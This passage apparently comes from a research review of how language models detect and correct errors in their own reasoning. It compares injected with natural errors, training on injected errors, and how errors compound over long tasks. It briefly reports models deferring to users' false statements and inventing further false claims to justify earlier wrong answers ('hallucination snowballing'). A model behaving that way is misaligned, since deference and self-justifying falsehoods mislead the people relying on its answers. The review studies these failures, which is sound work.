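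The 4.3–10.8% figures are not comparable with the 64.5%. The 64.5% compares how often models correct errors in their own turn with how often they correct them in a user's message, while the 4.3–10.8% comes only from the user-message condition. This sample cannot show how often a model corrects errors in its own turn, because it contains only errors that the model left uncorrected there. The share corrected in that condition is therefore zero by construction, and the formula would give a blind spot of 100% for any model that corrected even one error in the user's message.

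The closest comparison is with the correction rate for other errors in the user's message. Qwen2.5-7B corrected 57.6% of the errors in PRM800K-SC, whose problems come from MATH, but only 12.5% of its own errors on GSM8K and MATH. For Llama-3.1-8B, the rates were closer, at 18.1% and 12.4%. Even this comparison is unfair because of how the models' own errors enter the sample.

Suppose a model makes 100 mistakes, can correct 40 of them, and repairs 30 of those while it is still writing. The finished solutions contain the other 70. If a researcher shows the model these 70 as a user's text, it can correct at most 10 of them, or 14%, although it could have corrected 40% of the original 100. The rate is lower because of a selection effect, since the model has already removed the errors that were easiest for it to correct.

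Selection also happens earlier, when the model makes the mistake, because its own errors come disproportionately from problems it can't solve, while injected errors may fall on problems it can easily solve. PRM800K-SC is an intermediate case. It contains problems that a version of GPT-4 got wrong, but Qwen2.5-7B may be able to solve many of them.

For the three models in Tsui's check, this earlier selection probably matters more than repairs along the way. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (Lu, Teehan and colleagues, 2025) found phrases such as "let me check" in only 1–2% of outputs from Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 models, compared with 73% for DeepSeek's reasoning models and 96% for Qwen3. In the reasoning traces that *ReasoningFlow* (2026) analysed, models checked a recent step an average of 19.1 times per trace and the finished answer 6.1 times. The errors that a model did not correct despite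 checking this often would therefore be a far more selective sample.

Tsui interprets the 4.3–10.8% as a lower bound on the share of errors that a model had the knowledge to catch. A model may well have the knowledge and still fail to use it when it reads the text as a user's. But a model can also reach the right answer on a second attempt by luck, without noticing the error. Having each model solve the same problems again without seeing the faulty solution would show how much of the 4.3–10.8% comes from the second attempt alone.

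Selection matters less to a developer deciding whether to paste a model's finished work into a new conversation for checking. Only the errors that remain in the finished work matter there, and Tsui sampled errors of that kind. For these three models, the check would fix at most about one in ten.

Larger studies also find that models have trouble catching their own errors when they read them as external text. Lu and colleagues gave models problems with proposed solutions and measured how much accuracy would improve from keeping only the solutions the model accepted. If a model solves 60% of problems and 70% of the solutions it accepts are right, the gain is 10 percentage points. Across 21 models and nine collections of tasks, the gains were smallest when models checked their own solutions and largest when they checked solutions from an unrelated model family. Better solvers were also more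 likely to accept their own wrong solutions. Lu and colleagues suggest that reasoning models gain little because they have already checked their work while solving, which is another example of the selection effect.

### How far the case for injected errors holds

Tsui injects errors partly for practical reasons: good models rarely make mistakes on easy tasks, and each model makes different ones, so natural errors do not give every model the same test. The main argument is that a model that corrects an error in a user's message knows enough to correct it. If it then fails to correct the same words in its own turn, the cause must be something other than missing knowledge.

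Self-Correction Bench shows convincingly that a model can fail to correct its own error even when it has the knowledge to do so. A model that corrects 1 + 1 = 3 for a user but not in its own turn can do the arithmetic. The benchmark doesn't show how common these failures are among the mistakes models really make, because its design removes missing knowledge, which may be the most common reason a model's own errors go uncorrected. Injected errors can also differ in kind from a model's own. Tsui accepts the limit and describes the size of the blind spot as "a property of the controlled design".

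The rate at which models correct errors in the user's message is also an imperfect measure of whether they know the right answer. *Pushback in a Haystack* (2026) found that models often fail to object when a user states a falsehood in passing, even though they can identify it when asked to verify it. They objected less to a statement attributed to a textbook than to one attributed to a friend. If politeness or deference lowers the correction rate for errors in the user's message, the blind spot is underestimated.

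A more serious difficulty is that the two versions differ in more than the apparent author. When the error is in the user's message, the model starts a new reply and can work through the problem from the beginning, whereas after an error in its own turn it has to continue from a solution that already looks finished, and the easiest continuation is to stop. The 64.5% therefore reflects both turn position and authorship, and the design cannot separate them.

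Models may not treat text in their own turn as theirs. *Sleight of Word Benchmark* (2026) secretly replaced words in models' answers while the models were writing them. In one example, Qwen2.5-14B attributed the odd word to a typing error in the user's question, and in another, Qwen2.5-72B apologised for a mistake it had not made.

### Later tests of models judging their own work

Chen, Su and colleagues (2026), in *The Self-Correction Illusion*, tried to isolate the effect of the role label. They put a wrong claim into a model's earlier thoughts and kept the cases where the model did not correct it in the next two turns. They then asked the model to audit its reasoning, either with nothing added or with an exact copy of the claim labelled as a user's message, a tool's output or a stored memory. Across twelve combinations of model and task, covering nine models, adding the relabelled copy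 raised the share of replies that explicitly rejected the claim by 23 to 93 percentage points. The increase was significant in ten of the twelve combinations, each with 30 problems.

A control with Qwen2.5-72B tested whether a second copy of the claim would draw attention to it under any label. The copy raised explicit rejection by 53.3 points when labelled as memory, but by only 6.7 points when placed among the model's own thoughts. Replacing the word "memory" with a nonsense word lowered rejection from 70% to 30% of cases, so being outside the model's thoughts explains only part of the effect.

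Final answers changed much less than explicit rejections did. With the audit request alone, Qwen2.5-72B explicitly rejected 16.7% of the wrong claims but gave the right final answer in 76.7% of cases. Adding the memory label raised these rates to 70.0% and 80.0%. For Llama-3.3-70B, explicit rejection rose from 0% to 86.7%, while right answers fell from 70.0% to 56.7%. None of the changes in final answers was statistically significant. These models often recomputed the answer without mentioning the error. Tsui also scored final answers and found large gaps, but never asked the models to check. The audit request may explain much of the difference between those results and these.

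*Self-Attribution Bias* (Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues, 2026) came closer to separating authorship from position, and it used errors the models had made themselves. Models wrote patches for real software problems and rated how likely each patch was to be correct, while test suites established which patches worked. The chance that a working patch got a higher rating than a broken one was 0.99 when a model rated its own patches in a new conversation, 0.92 when the patch was in its previous turn, and 0.89 when it gave the rating in the same turn as the patch. For another model's patches, the chance was 0.99 even when they appeared in the rating model's own turn.

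In this task, position did harm only when the model had really written the patch. A test that pasted patches into the model's turn would have missed this problem, which matters for benchmarks that paste in errors. Stating who the author was made little difference in a related test on insecure code, and giving Claude Sonnet 4 more room to reason also made little difference. The 0.99 also shows that capable models can sometimes recognise their own mistakes very well in a new conversation, unlike the three small models in Tsui's check, although rating a patch is easier than repairing it.

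Results on whether a new conversation helps are mixed. *Cross-Context Review* (2026) reported that models found more errors when they reviewed a document in a fresh session, and suggested the blind spot as the reason without measuring it. A later reanalysis by the same author, *When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026), excluded a run of uncertain origin and found F1 scores of 28.6% in a fresh session and 27.1% in the original one, which is not a significant difference. The 150 errors were planted in 30 documents rather than made by the reviewer, and the fresh session also withheld the original request. Song could not verify the remaining records of same-model reviews either, so the reanalysis is weak evidence against an effect.

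Newer models do correct some of their own wrong decisions when they review them, but they also make some correct ones wrong. In *SIRIS* (2026), models decided whether recommendations still held when the simulator behind them contained errors, and then reviewed their choices. GPT-5.6 Sol corrected 31 choices and introduced 10 new errors. GPT-5.6 Terra corrected 17 and introduced 15, a net gain of only two.

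## Trained on injected errors, tested on the model's own: multiplication and Sudoku

Unlike Tsui, who moved the same error to different places, Wu and colleagues changed the source of the errors but not where they appeared. They trained small models to notice and fix injected errors, then tested them on errors of the kind such models make on their own. The models usually noticed far fewer of these, although in multiplication the injector could produce nearly all of the same wrong steps.

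### The training and the test

The method comes from work on self-driving cars. A model trained only on perfect driving drifted towards the edge of its lane, so its engineers randomly shifted the camera view during training and taught the model to steer back. Wu and colleagues applied this approach to three language models of 1 to 1.5 billion parameters (Qwen2.5-Math, gemma-3 and Llama-3.2). The tasks were multiplying two four-digit numbers and solving 4×4 Sudoku puzzles.

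For each task, they trained two versions of each model. One version saw only correct chains. For the other, 20% of the chains contained between one and four injected errors at random places. Each injection replaced a correct step with three steps:

1. the wrong step, such as 9,872 + 86,380 = 106,252, which carries a 1 too many
2. the sentence "Ah! I made a mistake"
3. the correct step, with 96,252

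Training rewarded the model for predicting the last two steps but not the wrong one, so it wasn't learning to make mistakes.

The team designed the errors after reading mistakes made by models trained on clean chains. In multiplication, half of the errors injected into addition steps were carrying errors. The others changed one or two digits or shifted the result by up to 100. In Sudoku, the correct chains filled only cells that had one possible digit left. Half of the injected moves were invalid, for example because they broke a rule of the puzzle, and half filled a cell that still had several candidates.

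For the test, the team took chains with injected errors and chains written by the version trained on clean data, and cut each one off just after its first wrong step. The version trained on errors then continued each chain. It got credit for recognizing the error if its next step was "Ah! I made a mistake", and for correcting it if the step after that was also right.

The natural errors therefore came from a twin of the tested model that differs from it only in training data, which makes them close to the tested model's own errors but not identical. Both the natural and injected errors appeared in an unfinished chain that the model had to continue, so the blind spot for errors in a model's own turn cannot explain a difference between them.

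### Recognition falls, and correction falls further

| Model and task | Measure | Injected errors | Twin's errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, Sudoku | recognition | 94% | 8% |
| gemma-3, multiplication | recognition | 83% | 20% |
| Qwen2.5, multiplication | recognition | 100% | 78% |
| Qwen2.5, multiplication | correction | 99% | 40% |

Both rates dropped sharply in every combination of model and task except Qwen2.5 on multiplication, where the drop was milder. Making the models' output more random did not close the gap, which stayed above 40 points for gemma-3 and Llama-3.2 on multiplication.

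Training on injected errors also did little to improve final answers. Accuracy rose by less than 5 points on multiplication. On Sudoku, it rose by roughly 10 points for Qwen2.5 and Llama-3.2 and not at all for gemma-3.

Qwen2.5 corrected 40 of 100 multiplication errors made by its twin, recognised another 38 without correcting them, and missed 22. Often it announced a mistake and then wrote the same wrong step again. The paper is inconsistent about how often this happened. It reports a rate of 25% of Qwen2.5's uncorrected multiplication cases, but also says that models which recognise an error without correcting it almost always repeat it, which would put the rate at about 63% (38 of 60).

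### Why the coverage check matters

In multiplication, the result probably isn't explained by types of error missing from the injector. A model trained on carrying errors may fail to detect a miscopied digit, so Wu and colleagues checked whether the injector could produce the twins' own errors. They took 100 chains with errors from each twin, went back to the point just before the first wrong step, and drew 10,000 wrong steps from the injector. At least one draw matched the twin's error exactly in 95.3% of cases for Qwen2.5, 99.0% for gemma-3 and 96.0% for Llama-3.2.

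So an error type missing from training does not explain the drop in multiplication. They ran no such check for Sudoku, which had the largest reported drop. But any wrong Sudoku move is either invalid or fills a cell that has several candidates, and the injector produced both kinds.

However, an error counts as covered if it matches just one of 10,000 draws, so a covered error can still be very rare in training. The injector had more than a 15% chance of producing the exact error in 70% of cases for Qwen2.5, but in only 30% for gemma-3. Qwen2.5 also had the smaller drop, as expected if the frequency of each error in training matters. But Qwen2.5's twin got 92% of multiplication answers right, and this high accuracy could also explain the smaller drop. Two models are not enough to separate these explanations.

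### Errors that depend on context

Wu and colleagues conclude that a model's own errors depend on context. The injector can put a carrying error into any addition, whereas a model makes one at particular steps of particular problems. An injected error may therefore look the same as one of the model's own, but the two kinds occur in different places.

The tank problem shows why this could matter. A model that correctly calculates 25% of 240 as 60 can detect an injected 50 because it differs from the model's own result. If the model itself calculates 50, there is no difference to detect. A model that checks steps by comparing them with what it would have written will therefore catch almost any random error but miss the ones it makes itself. This would also explain why models repeat the wrong step after flagging a mistake.

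It can't be the whole explanation, because for 38 errors in 100, Qwen2.5 recognised that the step was wrong but failed to produce the right one. Wu and colleagues suggest that a model may learn to compute a step and to verify it in separate ways, without learning to use the verification to correct the computation. They don't test this.

The researchers also tested whether recognition dropped in multiplication because checking a step is about as hard as doing it. They added Sudoku, where a move is easy to check against the rules but takes some search to find. Recognition of the model's own errors still dropped sharply.

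Difficulty is another plausible explanation. The selection effect in Tsui's check of models' own errors may also apply here. A model errs mostly at steps it finds hard, and it may be unable to judge any answer at those steps, whoever wrote it. Injecting a different wrong number at the same steps would help separate the two explanations. If models missed that number too, the step would be too hard for them. Otherwise, the problem would be that the original error is one they make themselves.

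The experiment also used models that are tiny by current standards and toy problems with a fixed format. It tested what models learn from fine-tuning on injected errors, so it does not show that a large model prompted to check a chain would have the same gap. The team didn't count how often models announced a mistake after a correct step, so some of the recognition may come from models that announce mistakes too readily. The training chains held up to four errors, but the test chains stopped at the first one, so the results don't cover errors that interact.

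The paper also suggests that its results help explain why reinforcement learning, in which a model practises on its own attempts, has worked better for self-correction. This explanation fits the results, but the team did not train a model with reinforcement learning for comparison.

### Larger models and mistakes they could have avoided

Theron (2026), in *Language Models Steer on Injected Uncertainty Tokens*, studied errors that models made in their own reasoning. Four open models with 7 to 15 billion parameters attempted each mathematics problem eight times and stated their confidence after every step. Theron kept the problems that a model solved in only some attempts, which left 2,017 chains with an error. Claude Opus 5.5 located the first wrong step in each chain using a reference solution. It had found the exact step in 85 of 100 faulty solutions from ProcessBench.

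Each model could sometimes solve these problems, so missing knowledge alone can't explain its errors. Yet the models' stated confidence barely changed when they made mistakes. At the first wrong step, average confidence that the chain was still on track was between 95.1% and 99.9%. Confidence fell by 10 points or more at 8.7% of Llama-3.1-8B's errors, compared with 4.1% of matching correct steps, and at no more than 1.6% of the other three models' errors. When a correct step was compared with a step at or after the first error, matched by position in the chain, the chance that the correct step had the higher confidence was 50–56%, where 50% is guessing.

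Theron then overwrote the confidence at the wrong step and let the model continue. Models corrected 3.7 to 22.5 percentage points more of their errors when the confidence was set to 10% instead of 95%. The same edit after a correct step lowered the share of problems solved by up to 22.8 points. Theron concludes that models are held back by failing to detect errors rather than failing to repair them. This is only partly convincing, because even when explicitly told to rethink, models corrected at most 38.5% of their errors.

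Stated confidence is also a poor measure of doubt when it almost never leaves the high nineties, and a model might show doubt in other ways. Theron also did not inject any reasoning errors for comparison. The study shows that these models' own errors have little effect on their stated confidence, but injected errors might have just as little.

### How closely injected errors resemble natural ones

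Few teams check whether their injected errors look like the mistakes models make. Yee, Li and colleagues (2024) did so on a small scale in *Dissociation of Faithful and Unfaithful Reasoning in LLMs*. They changed a number in a model's own correct solution to a word problem, removed everything after it, and let the model continue.

How often GPT-4 still reached the right answer depended heavily on the injected error. On grade-school problems from GSM8K, it recovered from 95.0% of errors in copying an earlier number and 78.6% of errors in a newly calculated one. When the wrong result also appeared a second time, it recovered from only 26.5%. Llama-3 70B recovered more often from larger errors on GSM8K, with a rate of 31.7% for errors that were off by 1 and 79.3% for those off by 101.

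In one solution with a repeated error, Carmen has $100, Samantha has $25 more than Carmen, and Daisy has $50 more than Samantha. The team changed Samantha's $125 to $123 in both places. GPT-4 then gave Daisy $173 and added $100, $125 and $173. It had restored Samantha's amount without noting the correction, but kept the amount for Daisy that it had calculated from the wrong figure, so the total was still wrong.

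Yee and colleagues then examined 74 wrong chains that GPT-4 had produced on its own. Seven (9%, with a 95% interval of roughly 5% to 18%) contained a calculation error that was carried forward, like the ones they had injected. They reasonably call this preliminary evidence that such errors occur naturally, but a recovery rate for repeated calculation errors describes a small part of what goes wrong in GPT-4's own chains. They give no counts for copying errors or for calculation errors that appear only once.

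### A comparison that points the other way

In *Latent Veracity Inference for Identifying Errors in Stepwise Reasoning*, Kim, Falet and colleagues (2025) tested checkers on injected and natural errors and found no general drop in performance on the natural ones. The two tasks were logic puzzles about invented categories (ProntoQA) and everyday multiple-choice questions (CommonsenseQA). To inject errors, they negated each statement in a correct chain with a probability of one half, so a chain about salad might claim that salads do not mostly consist of leafy vegetables. For the natural errors, Qwen3-4B wrote the chains and GPT-4.1 labeled them.

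The paper compares ordinary prompting with its own search method, which looks for the set of true-or-false labels that best fits the correct answer. Both methods were given that answer, which a user normally doesn't have. The table gives the share of steps labelled correctly, with Qwen3-4B as the checker for the injected errors.

| Checker | Task | Injected errors | Natural errors |
|---|---|---|---|
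| Prompted model | ProntoQA | 59.0% | 74% |
| Prompted model | CommonsenseQA | 51.7% | 59% |
| Search method | ProntoQA | 91.0% | 92% |
| Search method | CommonsenseQA | 93.5% | 86% |

The prompted model scored higher on natural errors than on injected ones, while the search method scored about the same on one task and lower on the other. The prompted model's higher scores don't show that natural errors are easier to find, because scores depend on how many steps are wrong. A checker that accepts every step gets about 50% on the injected chains, where half the steps are wrong. If only one in five steps were wrong in the natural chains, the same checker would get 80% there. The share of natural chains that the prompted model labeled completely correctly rounded to 0% on both tasks.

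The placement of injected errors can matter as much as their origin. When Kim and colleagues negated statements only in the first half of each ProntoQA chain, a prompted Qwen3-8B labelled 85.7% of steps correctly, compared with 67.8% when the errors were spread evenly.

To correct errors, they trained a version of Qwen3-4B to label steps without seeing the answer, and then negated the statements it marked as false. This raised the share of right answers by 10 to 12 points on chains with injected errors, and from 71.2% to 73.0% on natural chains. These results look more like those of Wu and colleagues. The gains on injected and natural chains aren't directly comparable either, because every injected chain needed repair, while most of the natural ones already led to the right answer.

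### Inserted and natural bugs in code

Injected errors are not always easier to detect than a model's own. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) describes how OpenAI trained CriticGPT, a critic based on GPT-4, to find bugs in code written by ChatGPT. Experienced programmers inserted subtle bugs into the code and were asked to make each one hard enough that an existing critic missed it in at least one of three attempts. ChatGPT's own bugs came from answers that a human rater had already marked down for a clear problem.

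The inserted bugs were more severe on average and harder for people to catch, because they had to get past a critic, while the natural bugs were ones that someone had already caught. Natural bugs that nobody has caught may be much harder to find. CriticGPT reported problems in some ChatGPT answers that a first rater had called flawless, and reviewers agreed in 24% of these cases that the problem substantially lowered the answer's rating. Without the critic's help, a second rater marked answers rated flawless down that far only 6% of the time. On difficult programming-contest problems, critics did not significantly help people tell ChatGPT's working solutions from its failing ones.

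Training mostly on inserted bugs did carry over to natural ones here. People preferred CriticGPT's critiques of natural bugs to human-written ones in 63% of comparisons. It also found more natural bugs, with fewer false claims, than a version of ChatGPT trained with similar resources. Critics trained only on unmodified code did worse on both kinds of bug, probably because raters disagreed more when they had no known bug to refer to. Training on injected errors can therefore work, despite the multiplication and Sudoku results. But CriticGPT was a far larger model, and it learned to criticise finished code rather than to interrupt its own reasoning.

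Training on inserted bugs transferred only partly to natural ones. The version of CriticGPT without an added search step did better relative to ordinary ChatGPT on inserted bugs than on natural bugs. McAleese and colleagues found that it had learned to leave out many kinds of error that were rare among the inserted bugs. They list the difference between inserted and natural bugs as a key limitation and propose training models to insert more realistic bugs.

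Prompting a model to do this may not be enough. When Wu and colleagues tried it, the model often admitted that it was making a mistake or wrote an implausible one. Juneja, Nathani and Wang (2025), in *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models*, instead trained a generator to write errors that fool a process reward model, while the reward model learned to detect them. Models were 3.4 percentage points more accurate with this reward model than with the strongest alternative, and 5.3 points more accurate on kinds of task it had not been trained on. However, errors that fool a checker may differ from those a solver makes, and better final answers do not show that the reward model catches more of the solver's own mistakes.

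Other designers choose the mix of errors to suit training. *Verifiable Counterfactual Supervision for Process Reward Models*, a 2026 paper, uses 20,000 injected errors and reduces the most common types so that they don't dominate. The original frequencies come from the symbolic rules that generate the errors, not from any model's mistakes.

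## How earlier errors raise the rate of later ones: execution of long tasks

A mistake in a reasoning chain can make later mistakes more likely, so a long chain with one error tends to have several. The stronger this effect is, the less typical a test case with only one error becomes.

### The argument from exponential decay

In slides for a debate in March 2023, the AI researcher Yann LeCun argued that models that write their output one piece at a time are "doomed", because errors accumulate with length. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) states that this argument assumes that each step has the same probability p of being right, whatever happened before, and that the model never repairs an error. Under these assumptions, a run of n steps has no errors with probability pⁿ. At 99% per step, that is 36.6% for 100 steps and 0.7% for 500.

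By the same formula, a model with accuracy p per step can complete tasks of up to ln(s)/ln(p) steps with a success probability of at least s. For an even chance of success, 99% accuracy per step allows about 69 steps and 99.9% allows about 693. This 0.9-point increase in accuracy makes the longest feasible task about ten times longer.

The main reply to LeCun is that models can notice and repair errors. Suppose a correct run has a 1% chance of going wrong at each step, and the model has a 10% chance of repairing a wrong run at each later step. The share of correct runs then levels off at 0.10/(0.10 + 0.01), or about 91%, however long the task is. This reply has become stronger since 2023, because reasoning models often go back over their steps. But it holds only if the error can be undone and the model's chance of repairing it doesn't shrink as the run gets longer.

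Models now complete some very long tasks. In 2025, GPT-5 could add up 2,176 listed numbers in one reply and get the total right at least 80% of the time, while Claude 4 Sonnet could do so with 432. If GPT-5 never corrected an error, it would need an error rate of about 1 in 10,000 steps to do this. *Long-Horizon State Tracking in LLMs* (2026) cites a chain of 196 dependent tool calls, used to compute a checksum, as evidence against pessimism about long tasks. These successes don't refute the formula, because either a very low error rate or frequent repair could produce them.

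Small error rates still matter for current models. *Playing log(N)-Questions over Wikipedia Abstracts* (2026) describes a guessing game that may require correct answers in all ten rounds. Five leading models gave wrong answers in 0–3.5% of rounds. At 3.5%, about 30% of ten-round games would contain a wrong answer.

### Why the success rate cannot reveal compounding

The assumption of a constant error rate can be badly wrong without affecting the success rate. Suppose two models attempt tasks of 100 steps, both starting with an error rate of 1% per step. The first model's rate stays at 1%, while the second's rises to 5% after its first error. Both complete 0.99¹⁰⁰ = 36.6% of runs without error, because the higher rate applies only to runs that have already gone wrong.

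The flawed runs, 63.4% of the total, look very different:

1. With a constant rate, the mean number of errors over all runs is 100 × 0.01 = 1. All of them fall in the flawed runs, so a flawed run has 1/0.634 = 1.58 errors on average.
2. One of these is the first error. The other 0.58 come from the steps after it, at 1% per step, so on average 57.7 steps remain after the first error.
3. At 5% per step, the same 57.7 steps produce 2.89 further errors, which brings the mean to 3.89.

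| | Rate stays at 1% | Rate rises to 5% |
|---|---|---|
| Runs without error | 36.6% | 36.6% |
| Mean errors in a flawed run | 1.6 | 3.9 |
| Flawed runs with exactly one error | 58% | 14% |
| Steps that are right, over all runs | 99.0% | 97.5% |

A benchmark of single errors would therefore represent most of the first model's flawed runs but only one in seven of the second's. The success rate does not distinguish the two models. The average accuracy per step does, but it is misleading on its own. Putting the second model's 97.5% into the formula pⁿ gives a predicted success rate of about 8%, which is too low because the formula spreads errors evenly over runs, while the model's errors are concentrated in some of them.

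To detect compounding, researchers have to count the errors within each run and record where they occur. This isn't enough to show that one error causes the next, because a model also makes more mistakes from the start on harder problems. Separating the two explanations requires changing the errors in a model's history while keeping everything else the same.

### A running sum with errors in its history

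Sinha and colleagues used a task that requires no planning and no outside knowledge. The prompt lists 100 common five-letter words, each with a whole number between −99 and 99. Each turn names one word, and the model adds that word's number to a running total and replies with only the new total. If the first two words are "alarm" (88) and "coach" (−31), the correct replies are 88 and 57.

A turn counts as right if the model changed its previous total by the right amount, even if that total was wrong. Suppose the model replies 58 instead of 57, and the next word is worth −64. A reply of −6 counts as right, although the true total is −7. The measure therefore counts only new errors, so it can be used to test whether earlier errors make later ones more likely.

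The team tested Qwen3 and Gemma 3 models with 4 to 32 billion parameters. All but the two smallest were almost perfect on the first turn, but even the best, Qwen3-32B, had made a mistake in more than half of its runs within 15 turns. Accuracy on individual turns also fell as runs went on.

Accuracy could fall during a long task because the conversation grows longer or because it contains mistakes. To separate these causes, the team replaced the model's earlier replies with artificial ones, chose what share of them were wrong, and measured accuracy at turn 100. When the history has no errors, any drop in accuracy between turn 1 and turn 100 must come from length. Histories with different error rates have the same number of turns, so any difference in accuracy between them must come from the errors.

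Accuracy at turn 100 was below its starting level even when the history contained no errors, and it fell further as the share of wrong replies in the history rose. Sinha and colleagues call the effect of these earlier errors self-conditioning.

Larger models stayed accurate over longer tasks, but they were no less affected by earlier errors. Kimi K2, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-235B, which all have more than 200 billion parameters, were nearly perfect at turn 100 when their history contained no errors, but their accuracy still fell as more errors were added. A possible explanation is that models learn from the examples in their context. This helps when the examples are correct, but after a series of wrong answers, another wrong answer may become the most likely continuation.

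The experiment measures whether models make further errors, not whether they detect old ones, since nobody asked them to check anything. The scoring penalises detection to some extent, because a model that noticed an old mistake and restored the true total would change its previous total by the wrong amount, which counts as an error. This penalty probably doesn't explain the results, because restoring the total at turn 100 means adding up a hundred numbers, and without written reasoning even the largest models could not reliably add more than six in one turn.

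A script injected these errors into the model's own turns, where Tsui's experiments also placed them. Accuracy also fell during unaltered runs, which suggests that models' own mistakes have a similar effect, although the length of the runs contributed to that fall too.

### Reasoning before answering, and other remedies

Self-conditioning disappeared when the Qwen3 models reasoned before each answer. Their accuracy at turn 100 stayed stable even when every earlier reply was wrong. Sinha and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning may train a model to reach the right answer instead of continuing the pattern, and that deleting the reasoning from earlier turns, as the setup did, may have weakened the influence of those turns. The models' reasoning did not refer back to their earlier answers, so they may have stayed accurate by ignoring the earlier errors, without detecting any.

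Gemma 3 models prompted to think step by step still performed worse as the share of errors in their history rose, although the faulty reasoning in that history had to be generated artificially.

The team also told models to recheck the previous total at every turn. This helped the Gemma 3 models at first, but the extra text filled their context window sooner, and accuracy then collapsed. The Qwen3 reasoning models hardly benefited, and they sometimes made new arithmetic errors while rechecking.

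Showing the model only its most recent turns worked better. This is possible because the running sum depends only on the last total and the new number, which is not true of most real tasks. It also prevents new errors without correcting old ones, so a wrong total carries into later totals even after the turn that caused it is no longer shown. *LEAD* (2026) likewise found shortening the context less effective than dividing a long task into isolated steps.

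### Wrong answers that invite repetition

*Pigeonholing* (Nam, Chidambaram and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models on different tasks. It asked models the same question several times and put wrong answers in the model's earlier turns. For mathematics and code, the wrong answers were usually the model's own most common mistake, so they were more realistic than most injected errors. On problems about shapes in space, the next answer was 37% less accurate on average across GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. On programming problems, accuracy fell 36% after five wrong turns.

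Accuracy fell further when the conversation contained more mistakes. In three small open models on six multiple-choice collections, it fell by 10–42% after one wrong answer and by 24–62% after five. These models mostly failed by repeating the mistake. Nam and colleagues tested seven small models on a set of graduate-level science questions and found that 45–87% of their wrong choices matched the one in the conversation after two turns with wrong answers, and 75–99% did after ten. About a third would match by chance, since each question has three wrong options.

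Gemini 2.5 Pro got worse on the spatial problems even though it could reason before answering, which seems to conflict with the result for Qwen3. The difference between the tasks may explain this. When a model answers the same question again, it can copy its earlier answer. In the running sum, an old total is almost never the right reply to a new turn, so earlier errors can reduce accuracy only by setting a pattern of wrong answers that the model continues.

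Training on injected errors helped models ignore wrong answers in the conversation but did not reliably help them correct their own answers over several attempts. According to Nam and colleagues, one reason is that a model may be unable to solve the problem at all.

Failed attempts can have the same effect in small models that write code. *Try Again, Don't Look Back* (2026) found that keeping a model's own failed program in the prompt during its next attempt lowered its score by 6.1 percentage points. Adding a similar length of correct programs for other tasks did not lower the score. The test used real mistakes, but the failed and correct programs differed in relevance as well as correctness. The largest model, with 7 billion parameters, showed no drop.

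A model may repeat a failed action even after being clearly told that it failed. In *Feedback That Backfires* (2026), models with up to 1.7 billion parameters became more likely to make a tool call again after seeing it fail. Most of the increase came simply from having the call in the context.

In 2023, Muru Zhang and colleagues described a related pattern, which they called hallucination snowballing. After giving a wrong answer, a model makes further false claims to support it, including some that it can identify as false when shown them separately. This differs from self-conditioning because the later errors serve to justify the earlier answer, whereas a slip at turn 100 of the running sum doesn't support any earlier slip.

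Not every task shows a compounding effect. *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026) reports the opposite result for a simple counter, but warns against applying that result to arithmetic. The paper tested a single model family without reasoning, mostly with 20 runs per condition.

Sinha and colleagues read published descriptions of failed agent runs and looked for cases where earlier mistakes seemed to lead to more. They found this pattern in roughly 20% of failures on GAIA (questions that require research with tools), 33% on WebShop (online shopping) and 48% on ALFWorld (household tasks in a text-based simulation). These estimates lack a control, so they may include mistakes with other causes. For example, an agent may repeat a failed search because it can't generate a better one, rather than because it is copying its earlier steps.

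### When an error remains outside the text

Deleting errors from an agent's history to prevent further errors can backfire, because an agent's mistake also changes something outside the conversation. Pakhomov, Pang and colleagues (2026), in *Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error*, took 319 unfinished runs in which an agent had saved a wrong value, such as the wrong venue in a weekly plan. They restored each run exactly, edited its history, and had GPT-5.5 or Claude Sonnet 5 take over. The score was the share of the next two or three unfinished entries that ended up correct.

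| History shown to the model that takes over | Entries correct at the end |
|---|---|
| Unedited | 50% |
| Rewritten as if the agent had saved the right value | 44% |
| With a note that contains no information | 51% |
| With a note that names the error and gives the right value | 66% |

The rewritten history and the informative note both contain the right value, but only the note makes clear that the entry still needs fixing. The edits also differ in other ways. For example, the note comes from the user, while the rewritten step appears as the agent's own action. Most runs used all 24 allowed steps, so some models may have needed more.

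A second test, in simulated everyday apps, varied whether a database change had taken effect. When it had not, a message reporting success instead of failure lowered the share of completed tasks from 45% to 28%. When the change had taken effect, the success message raised the share from 38% to 49%.

These results are consistent with the running-sum experiment. In that experiment, a clean history also contained a correct total, so the model had no mistake to repair. The agents' mistakes were natural, although other models had made them. The score measures recovery, so it doesn't distinguish a model that failed to notice the old error from one that noticed it and then made a new one.

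### Early and late errors

An early error can affect more steps, but it also gives the model more chances to correct it. In *Not All Errors Are Created Equal*, Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2025) tested which effect is stronger by injecting one error into correct solutions to grade-school word problems and having Qwen2.5-7B continue from the altered step. They concluded that late errors do more damage because a model becomes committed to its line of reasoning. However, the paper gives two conflicting sets of results for altered numbers.

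| Step with the altered number | Drop in accuracy, main text | Drop in accuracy, appendix |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 14.6 points | 59.9 points |
| 3 | 29.6 points | 60.5 points |
| 4 | 51.7 points | 61.7 points |

The rise with position is steep in the main text but almost absent in the appendix. For altered operators, such as a plus changed to a minus, both sets show more damage in later steps, but they compare solutions of different lengths.

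The figures in the main text come from four-step solutions, and they have a simpler explanation than commitment. The damage roughly halves with each extra step remaining after the error, as it would if the model had about an even chance of repairing the error at every step. Late errors would then be more harmful only because the model has fewer chances to repair them. A test for commitment would need to give the model the same number of steps after an early error as after a late one.

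Vaithinathan Aravindan and Kejriwal (2026), in *Fragile Thoughts*, also had models continue from one injected error in grade-school problems, but they always placed it in the last step shown, so their results don't settle whether early or late errors are worse. They do show that some models usually recover from an error in the most recent step. A wrong calculation cut Ministral 3B's accuracy from 80% to 22% and GPT-4o-mini's from 98% to 73%, but GPT-5.2's fell only from 99% to 92%, and Claude Sonnet 4.5's and Gemini 3 Flash's didn't fall at all.

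Both studies score the final answer, so they measure whether a model recovers from an error, not whether it detects one. In one example from Vaithinathan Aravindan and Kejriwal, the solution gives 40 − 7 as 89. Gemini 3 Flash pointed out the mistake and used 33. Mistral Large wrote that it would correct any mistakes and also used 33, but did not identify the mistake.

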